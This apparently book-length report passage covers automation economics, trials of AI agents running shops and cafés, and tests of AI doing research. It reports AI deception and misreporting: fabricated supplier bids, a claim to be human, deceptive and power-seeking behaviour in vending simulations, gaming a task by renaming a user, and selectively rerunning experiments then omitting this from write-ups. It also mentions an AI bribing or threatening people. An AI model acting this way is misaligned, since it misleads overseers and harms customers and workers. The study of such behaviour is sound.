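In Restrepo's model, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, and the rest goes to the owners of computing power. If wages were 1% of income, people who lived only on wages could buy only 1% of the economy's output. Some people conclude that full automation would defeat itself, because companies would have no customers.

The theory gives little support to the idea that a lack of customers would stop full automation, because owners can spend their income on more machines. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, most output consists of machinery, materials, energy and factories, which the industries buy from one another, and after breakaway the owners can finance this without anyone else's savings. Production could go on expanding for a long time with hardly any consumers, but full automation could leave most people with very little.

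Using some of the output for people would slow growth without stopping it. If everything were reinvested and output doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after five years. Binder estimates that if owners reinvested half, output would double every 20 months, so after five years both output and people's consumption would be eight times as large as at the start. He suspects that companies and countries would reinvest more than half to keep up with their rivals, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production.

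Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. He also argues that total wages would not fall below today's level, because people could set up a zone without AI and go on working as before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the machines for scarce resources. Robot factories would need land, copper and electricity, and their owners could outbid almost anyone. Restrepo thinks that AI would also help expand the supply of such resources, reducing the problem.

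Any sharing requires a government that wants to share, and Binder worries that governments would have less reason to. They have needed their people as taxpayers and soldiers, and rulers who live on oil money already find it easier to ignore the public. Full automation could put every state in that position. He also estimates that within about a decade of full automation, machines could give everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American, which would take more than ten times today's physical output.

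People's bargaining power would be greatest while the economy still needed their work, taxes and savings. Edhan and Hellman show that investors who expect wages to fall can profit by starting to reduce their reliance on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. Workers who wanted to own part of the machines would have to start acquiring a share just as early.

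## Trials of AI running businesses and managing workers

Whether markets or planners coordinate an economy, somebody has to run each firm. A manager sets goals, such as keeping a hospital's chilled water flowing within a budget, and divides money and staff among jobs, for example by buying a new pump this year and repainting the walls next year. The manager also deals with suppliers and customers, handles exceptions such as a pump that arrives with the wrong fittings, and is accountable if the water stops. Little of this takes physical skill, so companies can already try handing it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as email and a web browser.

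Many of the published trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Backlund says he is "quite sure" that AI will be capable of managing. The founders say they want to run AI-run businesses before others do, while monitoring every interaction. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Andon Labs opened a waiting list in September 2026 for Pion, an agent meant to run any company. Because the company has a product to sell, its accounts of failure are more persuasive than its optimism.

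### Project Vend

*Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic, working with Andon Labs, had its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

Andon Labs had similar results elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, although the team stepped in regularly. The agents handled small tasks well but planned badly and put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered customers what amounted to a loan at an abysmal interest rate.

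Anthropic's follow-up report on its office shop, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, check prices and delivery details in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

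Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedure. Claudius had been immediately quoting low prices and optimistic delivery dates, and the new instructions made it research both first. The quoted prices rose and the waits got longer, but both were realistic. A separate agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise also helped, probably because its job was clearly distinct from selling snacks.

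Adding a boss helped much less. Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge as chief executive, with power over financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. In one message, Cash set a quarterly target of $15,000, gave current revenue as $2,649.20 and miscalculated the difference by about $64. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots.

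Unusual situations caused the worst trouble. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive, and Anthropic's staff had to take back control of the company.

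Wall Street Journal reporters treated a vending agent more harshly than Anthropic's staff had. The agent, which had $1,000 and an AI chief executive, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. It went broke after the reporters talked it into giving away its stock.

In both phases, people delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when the agents got into trouble with customers. Anthropic suspects that training a model to be helpful leads it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

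### A simulated year of vending

In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the best models, could not run a vending machine profitably. She blamed weaknesses in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, which matter more in long, open-ended projects than in single tasks.

Researchers can measure this by running the same business many times in a simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which an AI agent orders stock, sets prices and pays daily fees. Each task is simple, but a run takes more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. An agent might misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then fall into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures did not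 cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

The current version covers a full simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that it adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. These were the leading scores in September 2026, from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*:

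| Model | Final balance | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | 14% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had turned a starting balance of $500 into about $5,000. So the best balance roughly tripled in less than a year, and even the model Cotra was discussing made a profit in simulation. Her claim makes sense only for a real machine with customers trying to cheat it.

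Some of the higher scores came from bad behaviour. Opus 5 made up supplier bids in reaching its score of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had shown deceptive and power-seeking behaviour, that the later Claude Fable 5 moved back towards it, and that models find ways to justify such behaviour to themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that it seemed to avoid collusion because it feared punishment by the simulation, whereas an earlier model had given ethical reasons.

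These results bear on setting goals, the first part of management. The instruction "Make as much money as you can" doesn't forbid many things that a decent shopkeeper would refuse to do, and a more capable agent may be better at finding them. Some of the models also suspected that no real people would be harmed, so they might behave differently in a real shop.

### Luna's shop

Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna's instructions were to open a shop and make a profit. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and on Fable 5 by July.

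Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It advertised for staff and held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). It turned down physics and computer science students because they had never worked in a shop. But people signed the lease and helped with permits. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day. It got one of its two employees to come in at the last minute.

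Stock was another weakness. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes candles of every size and smell, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and no price tags. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

The German trade report *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) gives revenue of about $20,000 after five months and a bill of about $20,000 for the AI model, with a little over $60,000 of the budget remaining. It adds that Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally costs $25. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000, because if the budget had to cover five months' rent at $7,500 a month as well as the AI bill, only about $2,500 would have been left for all the stock and wages. Andon Labs must be paying for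 some of this separately.

Luna was lenient about lateness. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and for months it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Finally Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Petersson said that a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. In July another employee said they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue".

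Staff appreciated the AI manager Luna's flexibility about time off. One told IEEE Spectrum that Luna was a "decent manager", but that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. Luna mistook a built-in electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking staff to pick it up. Staff sometimes ignored its requests to check something in the back, because nobody would have been watching the shop. Customers had to buy through Luna on a telephone, and when one asked for Olipop, a soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

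Luna was not accountable for the result. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post in its own name, Luna wrote that Andon Labs had given it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". But Andon Labs employs the staff, guarantees their pay and has stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law. Another program compares Luna's actions with its instructions and alerts the company if Luna breaks them. These protections for the workers are sensible, but they mean the trial never tested Luna without them.

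### Mona's café

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, run by an agent called Mona that at first used Google's Gemini. Mona handles hiring, the menu and ordering, and two baristas make and serve the coffee. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of its budget of over $21,000, mostly because of one-off set-up costs.

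Mona also ordered badly. One barista put up a "wall of shame" for purchases that matched nothing on the menu, including 10 litres of cooking oil and 15 kg of canned tomatoes, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Later Mona made the opposite mistake. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report, says that Mona stopped ordering fresh food because unsold pastries were being thrown away over the summer. The only thing left to eat was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper, so office workers and families who came in at lunchtime left. Waste fell to zero, but Mona apparently never linked the lost customers to the lack of food.

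A newer OpenAI model hadn't fixed this by November. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales most days, and that on many of those days Mona's AI bill equalled or exceeded the takings. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby handles the till and technical problems, though Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) says she rarely visits.

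Cotra's example has therefore held up fairly well. Agents have become much better at running the simulated business, and Anthropic's office machines made money with people checking purchases and fixing problems, but neither of the two real shops has made a profit. Many human-run cafés also lose money in their first year, so the losses are weaker evidence than the kind of mistake behind them. A new human manager might order too many tomatoes, but would probably notice that customers wanted lunch.

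### Office projects and a simulated company

A shop needs a stream of small decisions, whereas much office management consists of projects that end in a document, a budget or a design. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software company for a test called *TheAgentCompany*. An agent gets 175 tasks, such as arranging a meeting or reviewing job applications, and has to find files on the company's internal websites and ask colleagues, played by other AI models, for information. Each task has checkpoints worth points, and the score for a task is

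*S* = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the agent finished the whole task and 0 if it didn't. An agent that earns three points out of four but doesn't finish therefore scores 37.5%, instead of 75%.

The best agent finished 24% of the tasks in 2024, and a later one finished about 30%. One agent that couldn't find the right person on the company's chat system renamed another user to match. These models are several generations old, and current ones would surely do better, but the renaming resembles Mona's zero waste because both agents followed an instruction literally and defeated its purpose.

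Other tests use real work. For GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their jobs. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model did at least as well as the professional in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published a month later, used 240 complete freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges accepted the best agent's work as a replacement for the freelancer's in only 2.5% of the projects.

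The gap between one half and one fortieth probably comes from differences in the tasks. GDPval gives agents a clear brief and usually asks for one product. A freelance project may need several files that fit together, and one broken file can ruin the whole project.

Scores have risen since. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in 2026 Claude Opus 5 ranked first on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests of agents doing office work, both run by the firm Artificial Analysis. It also led on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently agents work out the rules of games they have never played, with a score of 30.2%, nearly four times that of the next model. Working out unfamiliar rules is closer to handling exceptions than writing a good report is, and it is where the models are weakest.

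Opus 5 cost an average of about $2 a task on Artificial Analysis's tests, far less than a professional would charge. Luna and Mona were expensive because a manager has to keep watching the shop whether or not anyone comes in, so the AI bill grows with opening hours while revenue depends on customers.

### Software that already manages people

Older and simpler software manages far more people than Luna does. Researchers call this algorithmic management, which includes any program that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers, with or without AI. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions.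 More than a quarter of the users worried that it was unclear who was accountable when a tool got something wrong.

Ride-hailing companies went furthest early on in automating management. Rosenblat and Stark (2016) studied Uber's drivers in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*. The app offered drivers trips without showing the destination and gave them a few seconds to accept. Passengers rated drivers after each trip, and drivers whose average fell too low could lose access to the app. The researchers argued that this made passengers do the work of middle managers. Uber had automated the allocation of work but still relied on millions of people to judge its quality.

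Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2019 that Amazon's warehouse software tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. One Baltimore warehouse dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. Unlike Luna, such software applies its policy consistently, but it can't easily distinguish a slow worker from one delayed by badly stocked shelves.

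Shift-planning software may have the wrong goal, even by the firm's own standards. Shops often use it to match staffing to the expected number of customers, which leaves workers with hours that change at short notice. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gap clothing shops. Shops that gave staff steadier hours sold 7% more, and sales per hour worked rose by about 5%. The usual schedules had not accounted for the value of experienced staff who turn up reliably.

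All these systems manage people doing one well-defined kind of work whose results are easy to count. Engineers and human managers decide what to count and step in when the counts are misleading. A general agent such as Luna can handle a much wider range of situations but so far applies rules less reliably. Combining the two approaches seems a natural next step, and Anthropic's success with checklists suggests that it would help.

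### Orders through an earpiece

Cotra and Lee both expect AI to direct people doing physical work before robots can replace them. Many warehouses have used a narrow version of this for years. A voice in a headset tells a worker which shelf to go to, the worker reads out a check number to confirm the location, and the voice gives the quantity to pick. Workers need little training because the computer tracks where everything is.

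In Cotra and Lee's version, the AI would direct every kind of work, including repairs. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything that people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra guessed that the AI would need a thousand human helpers. Lee objects that an AI society needing only a thousand bodies could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them, so it would depend on people only if there were far more than a thousand leftover jobs.

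Luna's shop is the closest thing to a trial, but its employees supplied judgement as well as labour. They ignored the order to leave the shop floor and left the electrical cover where it was. In a chip plant, an untrained worker with an earpiece wouldn't know which orders to ignore. An AI that is right 99% of the time might do well with experienced staff but badly with beginners who obey every order.

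This difficulty may not last long. In an experiment with Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a person successfully talked a robot through cooking a sweet potato. The coaching worked because the person knew the job and could see what was happening. An AI with good enough vision and knowledge could also coach a person, who would be much easier to coach than a robot. Improving the AI's vision so that it stops mistaking electrical covers for coasters is probably easier than building a robot hand that lasts ten years.

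Cotra also considers how many people would still be needed because tens of millions of workers can stop an AI system that depends on them by refusing to work. A system that depends on only a few hundred might manage with people it had bribed, deceived or threatened.

### From one shop to an industry

A shop manager gets quick feedback. Mona, for example, could have learned within a week that customers wanted pastries. A company that builds a chip plant waits years to find out whether it chose the right size and place, and by then it can't undo the decision. The longest simulation covers a year, and the real shops have been open for less than that. Nobody has tested whether an agent can keep to a ten-year plan or abandon one for good reasons.

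Both shops also rely on competent outside businesses. Luna buys much of its stock from Amazon, which finds the manufacturers, checks the payments and delivers the parcels. If agents ran the suppliers too, they might forget Luna's orders or make up bids, as Opus 5 did. Made-up bids would also distort the prices needed to guide production in a machine-run market.

Faults that AI managers share could do more damage at that scale. Seymour Cash was a poor check on Claudius because the same model ran both of them. If a handful of models managed most firms, a mistake like Mona's could appear in thousands of companies in the same week, much as the San Francisco blackout stranded Waymo's cars all at once. Human managers make at least as many mistakes, but they tend to make different ones from each other, so one firm's mistake benefits its rivals.

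A tiny shop makes AI management look worse than it is in one way. Luna's model cost $20,000 in five months, which would be a small expense for a supermarket, and ordering 500 loaves takes hardly more thought than ordering five. Larger companies also have records of what sold and what went wrong, which Luna and Mona had to collect from scratch. An agent running an established business might therefore do better than one that has to start a new one.

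The shops would also have to be allowed to fail. Mona told a visitor that profit was like oxygen for the café, but Andon Labs has kept it open without a profit. An economy without people would need its own way to close badly run firms and transfer their buildings and machines to better ones, and no trial has yet let an agent's business fail with nobody there to rescue it.

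## Tests of AI doing research and development

Even if AI ran every firm well, machines could not keep industry going for long on existing manuals and designs. If the seals in a plant's pumps start failing every month because the water now carries a new chemical, replacements will fail too, and somebody has to find a material that resists the chemical. Mines use up their richest ore first, and ore with half as much copper means digging twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Eventually the machines would need a better way to extract copper, or a substitute. Fungi evolve to attack wheat varieties that used to resist them, so feeding people depends on breeding new varieties.

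Research involves choosing a question, thinking of possible answers, testing them, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. AI research is a convenient test of whether AI can do all of this, because the experiments run on computers and require no physical work from the researcher.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their inventions with a recent human one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper on it. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access.

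On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over the existing one. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents had also repeated almost identical training runs many times. Scores vary at random from run to run, so the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method has no effect. Transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

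The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither matched its performance. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and stopped after several failed experiments. So the agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

The test is hard because Epoch compared the agents with a successful human attempt to beat a strong method, and most such attempts fail. But people who fail usually report that their method didn't work. In a society without human researchers, a false report of success could lead factories to install a useless seal in every pump.

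### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on whole research questions, whereas Epoch's agents had a score to improve. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differed from the old. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, computing time for experiments and web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

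The agents' two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. But the engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and worked out why their rented machines kept crashing. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents showed poor judgement. They began with hypotheses much like the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after trying them on small or hand-picked datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Each agent also ran its own AI reviewer, which repeatedly rejected its drafts for many of the reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

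Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results. If anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily. The opposite happened in Epoch's test, possibly because that test had a single number the agents could inflate.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The model is also no longer among the best. But when the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

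### Work inside AI companies

AI companies give their agents much smaller pieces of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely with the kind of work, according to figures from OpenAI and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

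| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a model's training | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

OpenAI acknowledges that the trend may partly reflect changes in the tasks staff hand over. A researcher can make good use of an agent that fails half the time by checking its work and discarding the failures. Without anyone to check, a project of ten tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts.

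People also came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI staff cited by iXBT. The staff thought they were still better than AI at picking promising directions, though one doubted this would last long.

Anthropic measures how independently its model Claude works on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026 Claude was working at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings of internal records, so the trend is more informative than the exact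 figure.

METR, where Cotra works, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful before publication, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. In quick informal polls, staff told METR that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR gave these polls little weight.

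Most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people. Cotra has defined full automation of AI research as the point at which a leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. A company whose AI doubled the speed of its researchers might still stop making progress without them.

### Why checkable problems go better

In the same year, AI settled mathematical problems that had been open for generations. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions one that had stood for 87 years. This matches the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, which a Fable model had refuted with a counterexample by July 2026. OpenAI has announced new results on old problems in geometry, cryptography and the theory of computation.

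The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take several numbers and return the same number of numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, another function of the same kind can undo the first. A function that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output would refute the conjecture, because no function can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

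Quick checking helps in two ways, the first of which is in training. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a computer can score millions of attempts at a problem whose answer it can check. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) note in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that recent progress has been most striking on problems of this kind.

Checking also helps when the model is at work. If each attempt has a chance *p* of being right, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is

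1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has one chance in a thousand of being right, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts is right is more than 99%, and a perfect checker will pick out the right answer. Some of the year's proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. But a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers will pass about five good answers and 50 bad ones, so about ten out of eleven accepted answers will be wrong.

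There are only poor ways to check open-ended research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft, but since the experts rejected both final papers, nobody knows whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The proofs make it hard to argue that AI lacks originality, but it seems to be weak at judging its own ideas when no quick test exists. That would also explain why the models that do so well in mathematics did badly in Epoch's test.

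Agents do well on some parts of AI research where results can be checked. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had an agent search for the best mixture of data to train a small model that understands images, with everything else held fixed. The agent raised the model's score from 58.8% to 62.8% using 11,000 hours of computing, while people had used more than 200,000 hours to develop the mixture it beat. In a similar test by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents tried to speed up a model's training, but none came up with a fundamentally new method.

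TasteVal tests how well models plan experiments, which is closer to the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) explains that a model gets one of eight research problems, proposes experiments for a separate coding agent to run, and interprets the results. Opus 5.5 matched the best attempts of 24 experts while using 2.3 times less computing power. Since December 2025 the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, though the quality of the final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. The test's designers chose problems that give quick, easily checked results, so the models did not have to decide which problems were worth working on.

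In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organisation's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier trial. AI therefore also seems to be improving at judgements that can't be checked quickly, though more slowly and from a lower base.

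### Robot laboratories

In physical research, ideas can be tested by experiment. For example, soaking a new seal material in a chemical shows whether the material survives. But each experiment takes time and materials, and a person or machine has to carry it out.

Scientists have been automating research since well before chatbots. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), King, Rowland and colleagues described Adam, a robot laboratory that studied baker's yeast. Adam used logic to work out which genes might produce certain enzymes, chose experiments to test its hypotheses, grew the yeast and measured its growth. A technician only had to bring supplies and take away waste. Adam's experiments supported 12 of 20 hypotheses, and the researchers confirmed its conclusions by hand.

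A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make new solid materials. Its robots mixed powders, baked them in furnaces and X-rayed the results, while software interpreted the X-ray patterns and suggested new recipes. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski and colleagues reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

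*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. In about two thirds of its reported successes, A-Lab had probably made a known compound in which atoms of different elements are mixed at random, rather than the ordered compound that had been predicted. The robots did the heating competently, but the software misidentified the products. A-Lab's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but maintained that the laboratory had shown what it was meant to show.

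Language models have since taken over more of the planning. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes a project in which an OpenAI model wrote recipes for making a protein and robots at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston tested them. The robots ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months, and the project cut the cost of making the protein by 40%. Ginkgo's founders say people still have to supply the right questions and constraints.

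The most complete system so far is AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in Nature in November 2026. A person types one instruction, and AI agents design the experiment and run it on more than 20 types of instrument, with robot arms carrying samples between them. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) lists four tests of the system. AutoDNA matched experts' yields when making DNA, ran several procedures at once 3.2 times faster, stored a digital file in DNA and read it back exactly, and identified a known cancer mutation. Each test has a clear right answer or score, so none shows whether AutoDNA could recognise an unexpected discovery.

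People still restock AutoDNA's chemicals and service its machines, nearly the same chores that Adam's technician did 17 years earlier. Software has taken over much more of the thinking since then. A mobile manipulator that could do these chores reliably would remove most of the remaining need for people in a laboratory like AutoDNA, though repairing some of the instruments might require a laboratory technician's training.

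Less specialised laboratories need more human help. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, software combined about 60,000 known facts about yeast with new measurements and produced 1,933 hypotheses. *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* (The Brighter Side of News) reports that researchers then chose hypotheses about five amino acids for robots to test, and did some of the physical work themselves. The findings included a substance that partly protects yeast from formic acid.

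AutoLabs, software at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, translates a scientist's request into instructions for a chemistry robot. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, the robot completed only two of five test experiments from start to finish, and a person reviews the instructions before the robot starts. The software also checks its own plans. It caught more mistakes in the amounts of chemicals when it checked without a list of things to look for, but it sometimes added pointless steps, such as adding extra water.

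Kasat warned in *Scientists Must Leverage, Not Compete with, AI Systems* (2025) that in laboratories where methods change often, weeks of reprogramming a robot can cancel out the time it saves. AutoDNA's agents are meant to solve this problem by configuring the instruments themselves, but they can do so only for instruments that someone has already connected.

### From the bench to the factory

A good laboratory result still needs a lot of work before it becomes a product. Suppose a reaction that makes the new seal material gives off heat. In a flask, the heat escapes through the glass. A tank ten times as wide and ten times as tall holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much wall, so each litre has a tenth as much surface to cool it. A mixture that was safe in the flask may overheat in the tank, spoil the product or explode. Stirring also gets harder, and impurities that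 didn't matter in one batch build up when a plant reuses its solvents.

Engineers therefore usually build a pilot plant, a small version of the factory, to find these problems before paying for the full-size one. This stage can take a lot of research, as it did for penicillin. In 1941 a team at Oxford treated its first patient with penicillin from mould grown on the surface of a liquid, at one point in hospital bedpans. Making enough for an army required a strain of mould that would grow throughout a deep tank, cheap food for it, and a way to stir the tank and supply it with sterile air. Pfizer opened its first large plant of this kind in March 1944.

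None of the robot laboratories has taken a process through these stages without people. Today's systems could in principle do the individual steps, since a pilot plant already produces measurements that software can read. But somebody has to build the plant, take it apart when it clogs and rebuild it differently, and that work is closer to the pump job than to moving samples between instruments.

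Somebody also has to decide which results deserve a pilot plant. Alexander Fleming published his discovery of penicillin in 1929, but for about ten years hardly anyone recognized that it was worth purifying. At OpenAI, people set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to develop or release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning.

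Some of these decisions would be easy for machines that only had to maintain themselves. If seals keep failing, the machines can work out the value of a better seal from the hours of lost production, and they can easily tell whether a new one lasts longer. It is harder to decide whether to put years of work into a new kind of power station, or whether to follow up an odd result that has no obvious use. Those choices resemble the ones that agents handled badly in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and it takes far longer than six days to learn whether such a choice was right.

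### Learning physical trades

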